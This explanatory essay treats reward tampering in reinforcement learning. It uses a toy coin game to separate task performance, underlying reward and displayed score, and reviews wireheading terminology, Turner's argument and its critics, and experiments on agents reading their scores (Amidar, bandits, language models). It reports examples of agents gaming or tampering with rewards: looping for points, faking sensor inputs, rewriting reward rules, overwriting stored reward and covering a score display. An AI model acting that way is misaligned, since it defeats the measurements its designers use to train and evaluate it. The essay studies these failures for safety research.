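# Reward tampering through displayed scores: when an agent pursues the reading instead of the reward

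## What separates a displayed score from the reward and from the task?

Reward tampering is interference by an artificial agent with the process that produces or reports its reward. The term is used in reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training software by trial and error. The software receives a numerical reward for what it does, and a learning algorithm adjusts it so that behaviour with high rewards becomes more frequent. Theorists have asked for more than a decade whether a capable agent would find ways to raise the reward without doing the task. A narrower case arises when the agent can see a score, for instance in the corner of a game screen. If the agent came to pursue the displayed score, it might alter the screen even though this would not change its reward.

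In ordinary speech, "the score" can mean how well the task has gone, the number used in training, or the number the agent sees. These can differ, and the argument for worrying about displayed scores depends on distinguishing them.

### How reinforcement learning works

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook, describe a loop between an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time step the agent receives an observation of its situation and picks an action. One step later it receives a single number, the reward, and the next observation. In one example, an office robot collects empty soda cans. It can detect whether its battery is high or low, and it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go home to recharge. It gets a reward of one for each can and a reward of minus three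 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it.

An episode is one complete run, such as a single play of a game. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come in it. After step *t*, in an episode whose last step is *T*, the return is

G(t) = R(t+1) + R(t+2) + … + R(T).

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its actions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy as a mapping from past actions and observations to probabilities for the next action. In most current systems, a neural network computes this mapping, and its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters.

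Training consists of repeated updates to those parameters. A simple algorithm called REINFORCE shows how an update works; Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, used it on two small language models. The policy acts, and the algorithm receives a reward for what the policy did. The algorithm then subtracts a baseline, in their case a running average of earlier rewards. If the difference is positive, it shifts the parameters so that the same actions become more probable in the same circumstances, and if the difference is negative, less probable. In its simplest form:

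change in parameters = learning rate × (reward − baseline) × gradient of the log-probability of the actions taken

The gradient is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make those actions more likely. The reward appears only in the multiplier on this gradient. The policy doesn't receive it as an input when computing its next action, so it can go through millions of updates without ever perceiving a reward. The essay *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* (2022) contrasts this with teaching a dog to sit by giving it biscuits. The dog tastes the biscuit, whereas the model finishes a batch of episodes before a reward function scores them, and its parameters change before the next batch begins. The essay's closer analogy is a breeder who keeps only the dogs that sit. When training ends, the updates stop, and the frozen policy can keep acting with no reward at all.

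Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, proposes "cognition-updater" as a less suggestive name for reward. A later note limits the essay to methods that, like REINFORCE, adjust a policy directly, without a learned model of the environment. This limit matters because some designs include the reward in the agent's input. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter) includes the reward signal in what the agent perceives. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that receives an observation and a reward at each step. Conclusions about such agents do not automatically carry over to a network whose inputs leave out the reward. A displayed score narrows the difference by giving an ordinary policy a reading of a number it would otherwise never receive.

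### The coin game

A small invented game shows the difference between the displayed score, the reward and the task. An episode lasts ten steps. Collecting a coin takes two steps. A chime sounds on the first, and a hidden counter gains one point on the second. Training uses the counter, and a screen in the agent's view shows its value. The agent can also spend four steps covering the screen, which then reads 99 until the episode ends.

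*Task performance* is how well the agent does what its designers want, whether or not anything measures it. In the game, that is the number of coins collected. *Underlying reward* is the number that the learning algorithm uses to update the agent. In the game, the reward at each step is the amount the counter gains, and the return for the episode is the counter's final value. The *displayed score* is the reading on the screen. The chime belongs to a fourth category, *cues*, which are perceivable events that tend to accompany reward.

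An agent that collects coins from start to finish ends with five coins, and the counter and screen both show 5. An agent that first covers the screen has six steps left, enough to collect three coins. It ends with the screen showing 99 and the counter showing 3, and the update that follows uses the counter's value.

Let R be the counter and D = d(R) the displayed score. While the screen works, d(R) = R. Once the agent has covered it, d(R) = 99 whatever R is. Display tampering changes d without directly changing R. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, use a function of the same form, which they call a self-delusion function, but they place it one step earlier, between the value a human principal assigns to the state of the world and the reward the agent receives. If an agent sets its reward sensor to report 1 at all times, their function returns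 1 for every input, and the reward itself is then wrong. In the coin game, the reward remains correct and only the displayed score is wrong.

The reward can also diverge from the task when no score is displayed. Africa and Ting let a language model write one-sentence summaries of news articles, grade its own work, and receive the grade as its reward. The reward used in training climbed to about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, while accuracy, measured by comparison with reference summaries, stayed near 0.05. In a comparison condition, the model still graded itself, but the reward came from the measured accuracy instead. The same prompt asked for the self-grade in both conditions, but the grade was the underlying reward in the first and only a report in the second. A number is the underlying reward if the training update uses it as the reward, regardless of its label or whether anyone can see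 it.

### Other names for the same quantities

"True reward" is the phrase most likely to mislead a reader of this literature, because it can mean either task performance or underlying reward. A comment under Armstrong's *Defining AI wireheading* (2019) uses it to mean task performance, as opposed to the reward the agent receives. When a writer contrasts a display with the number behind it, "true reward" usually means that number, which is the underlying reward.

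The score in an Atari game can serve as either the reward or the measure of task performance. In ordinary training, it supplies the reward. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a learned model of human preferences supplied the reward instead. The agent found ways to get high reward from the model, and its game score collapsed. In this experiment, the model's output was the underlying reward, while the game score, which the researchers label "true", measured task performance.

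Other pairs of terms are easier to translate. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes intended from observed reward, and Africa and Ting distinguish intended from implemented reward. "Intended reward" scores task performance, while "observed reward" and "implemented reward" both refer to the underlying reward. The word "observed" is awkward in the coin game because the learning algorithm receives the counter, while the policy observes only a screen.

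### Display tampering among other failures

Leike and colleagues divide the ways of getting unearned reward into gaming and tampering. In gaming, the reward function rewards the wrong thing and the agent exploits the mistake. In a well-known case, a boat-racing agent circled one spot, hitting the same targets for points, and never headed for the finish. In tampering, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward, which it can do at several points.

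An agent may falsify the information that the reward function uses. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to register as having arrived, then stops driving. *MONA* (2025) describes a simple grid version in which a camera ends the episode once it detects a block falling into a hole, and an agent that blocks the camera's view can collect the reward more than once. An agent may also change the reward function itself. Everitt and colleagues analyse a grid environment where the designers want diamonds in a goal area and no rocks, but the agent can step on tiles that switch the reward for each between −1 and +1. The best plan for a standard reward-maximising agent is to set both rewards to +1 and deliver rocks as well as diamonds. Leike and colleagues list a third target, the machine register that holds the reward, which an agent with enough access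 could overwrite.

The table shows how each failure would occur in the coin game, with small changes to the game where needed. The screen is assumed to show the counter's value accurately unless the agent interferes with the screen.

| Failure | Example in the coin game | Task performance | Underlying reward | Displayed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a badly written reward | The counter pays for every pick-up, so the agent drops and retrieves one coin repeatedly | No gain | Rises | Rises |
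| Falsifying the reward's inputs | The agent shows a painted disc to the sensor that detects coins | No gain | Rises | Rises |
| Rewriting the reward function | The agent changes the rule from 1 point a coin to 50 | No gain | Rises | Rises |
| Overwriting the stored reward | The agent writes 99 into the counter's memory | No gain | Rises | Rises |
| Changing only what the agent sees (display tampering) | The agent covers the screen, which then reads 99 | No gain | No gain | Rises |

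The boundaries between the rows are not sharp. Everitt and colleagues count falsifying inputs as a special kind of gaming, since the reward function stays intact and only receives false inputs. The same physical act can also belong in different rows, depending on whether the display feeds into the reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent may conclude that its designers wanted the reward to be sent all along. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* retells their main example for general readers. A box displays a number between 0 and 1 that reports how good the world is, a camera reads the number, and the agent tries to maximise it. The agent can slip a piece of paper with another number between the box and the camera. This resembles covering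 the screen in the coin game, where nothing runs from the screen to the learning algorithm. In the box example, however, the reward equals whatever number the camera sees, so the paper falsifies an input and raises the underlying reward.

Majha and colleagues draw the agent's situation as a graph in which arrows mark causes. They show that an agent that maximises reward has an incentive to change what it observes if an arrow leads from observations to reward, and no such incentive otherwise. (They set aside the simpler reason to protect observations, which is that they help the agent act well.) In the coin game, where that arrow is missing, a pure reward maximiser that understood the game would leave the screen alone. Covering it makes sense only for an agent with some other goal, such as a high reading.

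Display tampering can also occur when the safeguard assumed in Sutton and Barto's textbook is in place. They place the computation of reward outside the agent because it defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". An agent that rewrites the reward function or overwrites the counter breaks this rule, but one that covers the screen does not, because the counter is still protected from it.

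### "Wireheading"

Many writers would call some or all of these failures wireheading. Majha and colleagues trace the term to 1954 experiments in which rodents compulsively stimulated their own brains through electrodes that researchers had implanted. Boing Boing's *Wireheading* (2020) traces it to the novels of Larry Niven, whose addicts run a current into the pleasure centres of their brains until they starve. AISafety.info's *What is wireheading?* describes the machine version as something reaching into the agent's head and directly raising a counter there.

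Papers use the word "wireheading" differently. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* reserves it for direct tampering with the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm, such as setting the reward register. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, applies it to an agent that rewrites the source code of its reward function. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues (2016) give the example of a board-game program that tampers with the sensor that counts the score. The definition in *Clarifying wireheading terminology* would exclude this example. Cohen and colleagues use the word for any intervention by an agent in how its own reward is provided. Africa and Ting use it for manipulation of the measurement process, including inflated self-grades.

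Armstrong's definition is among the broadest. He says an agent wireheads if it manipulates a narrow measurement channel instead of pursuing the goal the channel is meant to measure. He imagines a system whose task is to raise air pressure. The system wireheads if it rewrites its reward counter, seizes the world's barometers, or builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air. Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide is a bad outcome but not wireheading, because it raises the actual air pressure. Armstrong concedes that the line is vague, since the domes could grow until they merged.

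Covering the screen in the coin game is wireheading by his definition, because the screen is a narrow channel that normally tracks the coins and stops tracking them once the agent intervenes. The definition in *Clarifying wireheading terminology* and Cohen and colleagues' wording both exclude it, because the agent does not alter the signal that enters the learning algorithm. "Display tampering" is the safer name for the act because it specifies which number changes.

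## How could an agent come to pursue a score it can see?

A policy that never receives its reward as an input has no obvious way to pursue it. In *Utility ≠ Reward*, Mikulik (2019) concluded that the reward function can't be the policy's objective, because "one cannot be pursuing something one has no direct access to". A displayed score gives the policy some access to its reward, a case that a reader raised in the comments below the essay.

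### The indicator light

The commenter imagined a small light in the corner of a person's field of vision that comes on whenever the person does something to increase the number or fitness of their descendants. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet people mostly don't care about reproduction as such. If they did, Mikulik remarks, far more of them would donate sperm and eggs. The commenter reasoned that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, which made it hard for evolution to make them want it. If they had seen such a light, they might have come to want it on, and only later learned that a physical calculation controlled it. The commenter thought that an artificial agent that can observe its reward would likewise be more prone to develop goals aimed at the reward, and so more prone to tamper with the machinery behind it.

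The same commenter expected the light to help an agent judge which lines of action are promising. The agent would still have to make its own plans on difficult tasks, because a light that comes on after one success does not show how to reach the next. Designers would also have to remove the light eventually if they wanted the agent to work well where nobody measures success.

Another participant objected that the reward is often known only when an episode ends, too late to show it to the agent. The first commenter had assumed a running total, as in a video game, and granted that the light would have little effect on AlphaGo, a Go-playing program whose reward is zero at every step until the last. The objector then suggested joining several episodes into one long episode, so that the agent could see the results of earlier games while playing later ones.

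Suppose the screen in the coin game stays blank until a ten-step play is over. An agent that plays only once sees its score too late to act on it. Now suppose the designers join three plays into one thirty-step episode, the policy remembers what it saw in earlier plays, and the return is the sum of all three counters. The agent now sees its first score with twenty steps left, so it can repeat a route that brought five coins or abandon one that brought two.

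### Trained by reward, or maximising it

The phrase "reinforcement-learning agent" has two easily confused meanings. It can mean an agent whose policy was trained with rewards, whatever that policy now does, or an agent that picks whichever action it expects to bring the most reward. AIXI is an agent of the second kind, and it maximises reward by definition, without training. An agent trained with rewards may or may not become a reward maximiser.

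Mikulik illustrates the gap with a maze. An agent is rewarded for reaching the exit, and in every training maze the exit door is red. The designers then freeze the policy and move it to mazes with blue doors and scattered red objects. The agent may still find the exits, or it may break down and walk into walls. It may also go straight to a red object in every maze, as skillfully as before. It would then be competent and seem to have a goal, but not the one the designers rewarded. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a real agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right.

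A *display-seeking agent* acts to get a high displayed score, even where that score differs from the underlying reward. This distinguishes it from both a pure reward maximiser and an agent devoted to the task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues in general terms that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should also take similar motivations seriously, and that these carry different risks. Wanting a high displayed score is one such motivation. In the coin game, an agent that wants coins, one that wants a high counter and one that wants a high number on the screen would all behave alike until one of them got the chance to cover the screen.

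### Turner's argument against reward as the aim

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward. He expects reinforcement learning to produce few such agents, because each update strengthens the computations the network was running when it earned the reward. In his example, a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it drops rubbish in a bin, and the updates strengthen the robot's computations about rubbish, bins and the movements of its arm. Later the robot learns that the button causes the updates. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but the robot has no history of acting in order to be updated, and Turner sees no reason why it should start.

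He adds that a capable robot that wants rubbish in bins would have a reason to avoid the button. It could foresee that rewarding itself for button-pressing would turn it into a robot that no longer picks up rubbish.

Training that selects for high reward selects just as strongly for everything that reliably goes along with reward. If the goal is the only red object in training, an agent that seeks red objects does just as well as one that seeks reward. Selecting for high reward therefore need not produce an agent that wants it. Turner rejects the argument that it should, because the same reasoning would wrongly predict that evolution, which selected for reproductive fitness, produced creatures that pursue fitness.

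Some mathematical results guarantee that a learning algorithm learns the policy that earns the most reward. Turner's example is value iteration, which keeps a table of how good each situation is and passes the value of a rewarding situation back to the situations that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world carried an enormous reward, its value would eventually spread back through the table, and the agent would travel to get it. Turner argues that these guarantees don't carry over to the real world, because an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. A real agent can avoid the drug, or the button, and never learn how rewarding it is.

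A policy that keeps track of a visible score can learn something from it, because a working score rises when the agent succeeds and stays the same when it fails. Turner asks why a robot that tidies a blue room should form thoughts about reward any sooner than thoughts about blue walls. The comparison is fair for a robot that can't see its reward. It is weaker for a robot that can see a score, because the walls stay blue whether or not the robot succeeds.

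Turner describes a route to reward-seeking. If a person buys pizza because they expect it to be rewarding, and it is, the reward strengthens the habit of acting on such expectations. He also allows that broad training could favour this route. Solving mazes and writing sonnets have little in common except that both earn reward, so training on both would strengthen any computation about reward twice, and each specialised skill only once. He thinks reward would still end up as a secondary motive, because broad training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities. A score shown in the same corner of the screen in every task would also be common to all of them, so broad training could strengthen computations about the score in the same way.

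### What critics replied

The most direct reply to Turner's view concerns agents that understand their situation well. For them, the policy "do what I expect to be rewarded" gets more reward than "do the task" wherever the reward and the task diverge, so gradient descent should move towards it over time. Incomplete exploration prevents this only if the reward matches the task almost perfectly throughout training. Defenders of Turner's view answered that an agent might settle on the task early, while the two still coincide, and then protect that goal. Training may also never reach a high-reward policy if all the policies close to it do badly, because gradient descent moves in small steps.

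Whichever side is right in this dispute, it is still partly an open question whether an agent will pursue the display. While the screen works, the policies "raise the counter" and "raise the number on the screen" earn the same reward, so the pressure towards high reward favours neither. Which one the network learns depends on which is easier to learn, and the screen has the advantage of being in view.

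Another objection was that the policy may be less cut off from reward than the simple picture suggests. Many algorithms train a second network, called a critic, to predict future reward, and designers often let it share layers with the policy. The policy can then use internal features that track expected reward, even though it never receives reward as an input.

The example most relevant to displayed scores comes from one critic and uses a two-armed bandit, a choice between two levers. The left lever pays 1 and the right pays 0. A simple network with no inputs, trained with REINFORCE, learns to pull left every time. If the policy is then frozen and the payoffs are swapped, it keeps pulling left and earns nothing. If training resumes, the network switches only after many updates have undone the old habit. Turner's account fits this policy perfectly, since the policy learned an action without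 learning to pursue the payoff.

Suppose the agent is instead a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next and receives the history of its payoffs. It is trained with the same algorithm, REINFORCE, in a game where the payoffs sometimes swap, and then its parameters are frozen. After the next swap, it pulls the wrong lever a few times, receives a few zero payoffs and switches levers. REINFORCE contains no model of the levers, but the policy it produced behaves as if it had one. The critic concluded that an algorithm that does not itself plan for reward can produce a policy that does.

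The number of failures that it takes to switch is a matter of evidence. Suppose the better lever pays 80 per cent of the time and the worse one 20 per cent, and that before the latest run of pulls there was a 1 per cent chance that they had swapped. A zero is four times as likely if the swap has happened (0.8 against 0.2), so after *k* zeros in a row,

odds of a swap = (1/99) × 4^k.

The odds of a swap are 64 to 99 after three zeros and 256 to 99 after four. A policy that pulls whichever lever is more likely to be the better one therefore switches levers after the fourth zero.

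### Training a policy to read its reward

The recurrent bandit player is a small case of meta-reinforcement learning, in which designers train a policy on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one by itself. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to *RL²* (Duan and colleagues, 2016), short for "fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning". The recurrent policy in RL² receives its previous reward as an input. The slow learning is ordinary training, which adjusts the network's parameters across many tasks. The fast learning happens in the network's internal state as it receives rewards from the current task.

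Such training teaches the policy to use the reading because doing so raises its return. Suppose each episode has ten pulls, and a coin toss at the start decides which of two levers gives a reward of 1 on every pull and which gives 0. A policy that ignores its rewards gets 5 on average, whichever levers it pulls. A policy that tries one lever, stays if the reading is 1 and switches if it is 0 gets an average of 0.5 from the first pull and 1 from each of the other nine, for a total of 9.5. If the network happens to respond to a reading in this way, its return is above the baseline. The update then makes that response more likely next time, without anyone having to program the network to consult its reward.

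The resulting procedure can carry over to tasks outside the training set. Song and colleagues cite work by Laskin and colleagues (2023), who tested networks with frozen weights on bandit problems where the best levers were the reverse of those in training. The networks improved with experience, which they could not have done by memorising the good levers from training.

By the same reasoning, training shapes a policy around a displayed score to the extent that the score contains useful information the agent can't get elsewhere, and the agent will ignore a score that adds nothing. In the coin game as it stands, every coin is in view and worth one point, so the screen adds little and training puts little pressure on the policy to look at it. If half the coins were fakes that did not move the counter, and the colour of the fakes changed from episode to episode, the agent would need the screen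 to find out which colour counts.

### Language models that see their scores

Large language models can receive scores with no special architecture, because anyone can write a number into the prompt. Song and colleagues gave a model a task, scored its answer, and then asked again with all its previous answers and scores in the prompt, each score labelled "Reward". They never changed the model's parameters. In some rounds they asked for an answer unlike the earlier ones, and in others for the best answer the model could give based on the highest-scoring attempts.

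One test was the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played, and a second copy with a different prompt scored each step from 0 to 3 for how likely it was to lead to 24. Over 50 attempts, the model solved 90 per cent of the problems. It solved 49 per cent when it made independent attempts and an exact checker picked the best. In ScienceWorld, a text-based game of school science experiments that supplies its own scores, a smaller model beat the comparison methods by about 20 per cent after enough rounds.

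Performance dropped when Song and colleagues took the rewards away, which suggests that the scores mattered, and not only the chance to look back at earlier attempts. A version that only asked for something different each time did much worse. Their best evidence comes from asking the model for the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended, which it could not have known. They scored each attempt by its overlap with the real abstract. Independent sampling soon levelled off, while the model that saw its scores kept improving over 200 rounds. They also examined attention heads in Qwen3-32B, an open model. These components determine how strongly the network draws on each part of the prompt. In 29 per cent of the heads they examined, the attention to an earlier answer was correlated with its score, against the 5 per cent expected by chance.

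In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) left the model's earlier attempts in the prompt but reversed their scores, so that the best attempt had the worst score and vice versa. On two sets of programming problems and on ScienceWorld, the model still improved much more than it did with no history. Random scores, or no scores at all, worked about as well as true ones. In a second experiment, they gave six models a fixed set of earlier attempts at each programming problem. Of 360 pairings of a model with a problem, 147 showed an improvement, and true scores beat both random and reversed ones in only 14 of those.

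The scores had some influence, but the models were mostly imitating the attempts in their prompts. When Kwon and colleagues measured how often a model reproduced the best attempt in its prompt, the rate was 1.8 per cent with no scores, 3.0 per cent with true scores and 1.6 per cent when they labelled that attempt the worst. Both shifts are in the direction that reinforcement learning would predict. But moving the same attempt to the end of the prompt raised the rate to 13.2 per cent, and telling the model not to repeat itself barely reduced how often it copied earlier attempts.

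The two sets of results are compatible if the usefulness of a score depends on what other information the model has. A capable model can often tell a promising program from a poor one without seeing a score, but it can't work out the wording of an abstract it has never seen, however skilled it is. Kwon and colleagues also tested small and mid-range models and left out models that developers had trained specifically to learn from rewards in context. Such training would apply the same pressure as the lever game, and a model trained this way could well rely more on its scores.

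In both studies, the prompt invited the model to do better than before, so a model that was only following instructions would also try to raise its score. Neither study therefore shows that a model pursued a high score for its own sake.

### Using a score and wanting it high

An agent can treat a displayed score the way a driver treats a fuel gauge. The driver uses the gauge to decide when to stop for petrol, and doesn't want to force the needle to "full". In a 2026 talk on reward in natural minds, de Font Reaulx proposes something similar for animals. On this account, a biological reward signal is evidence about a deeper quantity of value. The mind tries to estimate and increase that quantity, and uses the signal only to update its estimate.

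For the coin game, the contrast fits on two lines. Let *d* be the current reading.

- Using the score: choose the action with the highest expected number of coins, given *d*.
- Wanting the score: choose the action with the highest expected final reading, given *d*.

The two rules pick the same actions when the screen works, but different ones when the agent can cover the screen at the start. Covering it destroys the information the agent was relying on, lowers the expected number of coins from five to three, and raises the final reading from 5 to 99. This makes covering the screen a bad move under the first rule and the best available move under the second.

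The frozen bandit player's switch after a few zeros shows that it uses its payoffs, but not which rule it follows. The switch could come from a policy that pursues payoffs, one that pursues a reading of 1, or one that follows a rule with no aim, such as "change levers after four zeros". Training could not distinguish these policies because a reading of 1 always meant a payoff of 1. Telling them apart requires making the reading false, as Hubinger proposed in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* after the exchange about the indicator light.

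An agent seems most likely to go from using a reading to wanting it high if it already predicts its future readings and chooses actions based on those predictions. By Turner's own account of how reward works, each success then strengthens that way of choosing. Training on many unrelated tasks with the same score display would make this shift more likely, as would tasks in which the agent can hardly judge its progress by other means. A clearly visible goal, such as a coin, makes it less likely, because the agent can predict and pursue the coin directly.

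Training offers some protection, at least against the act of tampering. An agent that stumbles on covering the screen finishes with three coins instead of its usual five, so REINFORCE makes covering less likely in those circumstances. An agent that stumbles on the reward button early in training, by contrast, gets a real reward for pressing it, so Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do. The update against covering might weaken an underlying wish for high readings, or it might only teach the agent to leave that particular screen alone. If the agent never has a cover within reach during training, the wish doesn't lower its reward and no update corrects it.

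## How can a test show whether an agent follows the displayed score?

An agent that wants reward and an agent that wants a high displayed score behave alike while the display is accurate. To tell them apart, a tester has to make the score and the reward disagree and see which one the agent follows. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* notes more generally that detecting a wrongly learned goal always means asking how a model would have behaved in other circumstances. With language models, testers can run this test by changing what the model believes about its grader.

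### Hubinger's reward side-channels

In 2019, Hubinger proposed a test called "reward side-channels" in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*. Designers train an agent that observes at each step the reward it received for the previous step. After training, they alter that reading and measure how much the agent keeps earning the original reward and how much it switches to raising the altered reading. Hubinger wanted the agent to have some form of memory so that it could keep track of its reward over several steps.

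He also asked for two comparison groups. Agents in one group never see their reward, which shows how well agents do the task without a reading. Agents in the other group see the reward for each available action before they choose. These agents should be the most likely to learn to follow a reading, because in many tasks they can pick the action with the largest number, which takes hardly any memory or planning.

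Suppose red coins moved the counter in training and blue coins did not. The tester rewires the screen, but not the counter, so that the displayed number goes up for blue coins. If the agent keeps collecting red coins, its goal is stored in the policy, which Hubinger calls internalization. If it switches to blue coins, it reads its goal from the environment, which he calls modelling. An agent might also wander and collect few coins of either color. Hubinger counts this as a possible result of internalization too, but it is weak evidence, because an agent confused by an unfamiliar input would also collect few coins.

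A switch to blue coins would be the most interesting result, but it would still be ambiguous. An agent that cared only about valuable coins, and not about the number on the screen, would also switch if it treated the screen as evidence of which coins are valuable. Hubinger was asking where a trained agent's goal is stored, and he remarked in the comments that most of his proposed experiments were not really about reward tampering. The agents in this one have no way to tamper with the display.

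### Experiments that come close

Nobody appears to have published a run of the full protocol, including its comparison groups. Suitable agents existed before Hubinger wrote, since RL² and the recurrent networks in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) both take their previous reward as an input.

The closest experiment comes from research on security. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) took a transformer that works out the best action in a new task from a record of earlier actions and rewards. They froze its weights and let it play a bandit game with five levers for 500 pulls. On 40 per cent of the pulls, an attacker changed the reward the agent saw, but not the reward the lever actually gave. The agent's regret, the amount by which it falls short of always pulling the best lever, rose from 11.5 with unaltered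 readings to 59.4 under attack. Pulling levers at random would give a regret of about 167. In a grid world with two goals, one worth twice as much as the other, the real reward per episode fell from 306.8 to 143.5 under attack.

So false readings alone can do a lot of damage to a frozen policy. But this network had been trained to predict the best action in many different tasks, with the right answers supplied, using the rewards in the record as evidence. It had never been trained to get high readings. Sasnauskas and colleagues then trained a second version while attackers tampered with its readings. Its regret under the same attack was only 24.8, though its regret with untampered readings was slightly higher (13.0). It had learned to discount suspicious readings. That makes sense for an agent that uses readings as evidence, but an agent pursuing high readings would have no reason to discount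 them.

Results for language models are mixed. Reversing the scores made little difference in Kwon and colleagues' programming and science tasks. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) gave models classification tasks and told them after each answer whether it was right. One model's accuracy at sorting bank customers' queries into 77 categories rose from 6.2 to 72.2 per cent. When the researchers removed or inverted the feedback, the models did barely better than with no examples.

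This shows that the models needed the feedback, but not whether they pursued it. Under inverted feedback, a model pursuing the reading "correct" would give wrong labels on purpose, but a confused model would too, so accuracy would be low either way. To tell them apart, a tester has to count how often each model earns a "correct" from the altered feedback and how often it earns the original reward, then compare both with the results of a model without feedback.

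### The score in Amidar

Atari games already show a score on the screen, and researchers noticed early that game-playing networks responded to it. They used saliency maps, which are heat maps over the input image that mark the regions where a change would most affect the network's output. Some methods calculate the effect of tiny changes to each pixel, while others blur a region or mask an object.

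Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, suspected that the displayed score was hurting agents' performance in Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball. Clearing the first wall of bricks is worth 448 points. A second wall then appears, and the screen looks the same as it did at the start except for the score. The best agents of the time got about 450 of the possible 896 points, almost none of them from the second wall. Saliency maps showed that the networks' predictions were sensitive to the score pixels, and Zahavy and colleagues suggested training an agent without those pixels.

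Michaud, Gleave and Russell report figures for that comparison in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020). Agents trained on the real game reward scored 360.3 in Breakout with the score visible and 258.5 without it. In Seaquest, the figures were 1,746 and 934. The agents seem to have benefited from the display, but the comparison doesn't include the spread between training runs, so chance may account for part of the gap.

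Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, altered the score while a trained agent was playing. They had surveyed 11 papers that used saliency maps to explain agents' behaviour, and found more direct experimental evidence for only 3 of the 46 claims. Their own agent played Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player must cover a network of passages and avoid enemies. They trained it with A2C, which learns a policy alongside a critic. The saliency maps almost always highlighted the yellow figure that marks the player's position, but they often highlighted the score just as strongly, which surprised the researchers.

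A reimplementation of the game allowed them to change the score directly in the game's internal state. They did this in four ways:

- **Intermittent resets:** the score returned to 0 every 5 to 20 timesteps.
- **Random values:** the score jumped to a random number between 1 and 200 at similar intervals.
- **Fixed value:** a single number between 0 and 200 stayed on the screen for the whole game.
- **Countdown:** the score began at 3000 and fell by between 1 and 20 at every timestep.

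Atrey and colleagues averaged 50 samples for each change over the first 1,000 timesteps. All four changes altered the usual course of the agent's accumulated reward, typically because the agent died early. They specifically mention degraded performance under the resets and random values, which scramble the order of the numbers. They plot the losses as curves but give no figures for their size.

The saliency of the score hardly changed. If saliency measured how much the agent relied on the score, one might expect it to change most where play suffered most. With the method that masks objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was 0.274 for the resets, 0.142 for the random values, 0.119 for the countdown and 0.041 for the fixed value. The blurring method gave correlations between −0.10 and −0.02. A saliency map can therefore suggest that a score matters,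 but it is a poor predictor of how play changes when the score is wrong.

The paper's main text describes all but one of the object-masking correlations as statistically insignificant, but the appendix reports all of them as significant except the one for the fixed value (p = 0.20). Neither version deserves much weight, because the p-values match a calculation that treats 1,000 successive timesteps of a game as independent observations, which they are not.

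### Depending on a score without wanting it

The experiment shows that the Amidar agent depended on the score. Atrey and colleagues considered two explanations. The agent might have learned to associate a rising score with higher reward, or it might have built a lookup table that links each score to an action.

The lookup table is plausible because Amidar is deterministic, so the same moves always lead to the same game. If the agent plays the same opening every time, a score of 57 always appears with the player and the enemies in the same places, and the number is enough to pick the next move. The agent's network also had no memory, so a rising score was one of the few signs of how far the game had progressed. On this account, a fixed score hides the agent's progress, a reset makes it repeat its opening moves, and a random value makes it play moves from an arbitrary point in the sequence.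 Each of these changes would get the agent killed even if it were not pursuing a high score.

*Bad Habits* (2023) shows how an agent's own routine can create such a shortcut. A green or purple signal at the start of a maze determines which of two goals gives a reward of +1 and which gives −1. The agent could remember the signal throughout, but once it has settled on one path for each colour, its location is enough to identify the right goal, because it is only on the green path after a green signal. The shortcut works until something pushes the agent off its usual path. Evidence from Atari games suggests that agents memorise routes there too. In an earlier test that Atrey and colleagues cite, researchers placed an extra pellet right beside a Ms Pac-Man agent's usual route, and the agent carried on without eating it.

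An agent can get all its information about its environment from its reward without showing any sign of pursuing the reading itself. Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as Observation*, trained policies whose only inputs were their past rewards and actions. These policies reached 66 to 95 per cent of the performance of agents with full information at moving a point to a target, balancing a pole and driving a car round a track.

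Their simplest example shows how this is possible. An agent is on a line, and its reward is minus its distance from the origin. A reading of −3 means that it is at 3 or at −3. It takes one step to the right. If the reading is now −4, the agent is at 4 and should turn round. If it is −2, the agent is at −2 and should carry on. The agent can therefore use the reading to work out its position. The car-racing policy sometimes left the centre of the track, which Byrd and colleagues interpret as a way of getting more information from the reward. Part of the training was also to imitate an expert, which encourages a policy to read the reward accurately but not to seek a high one.

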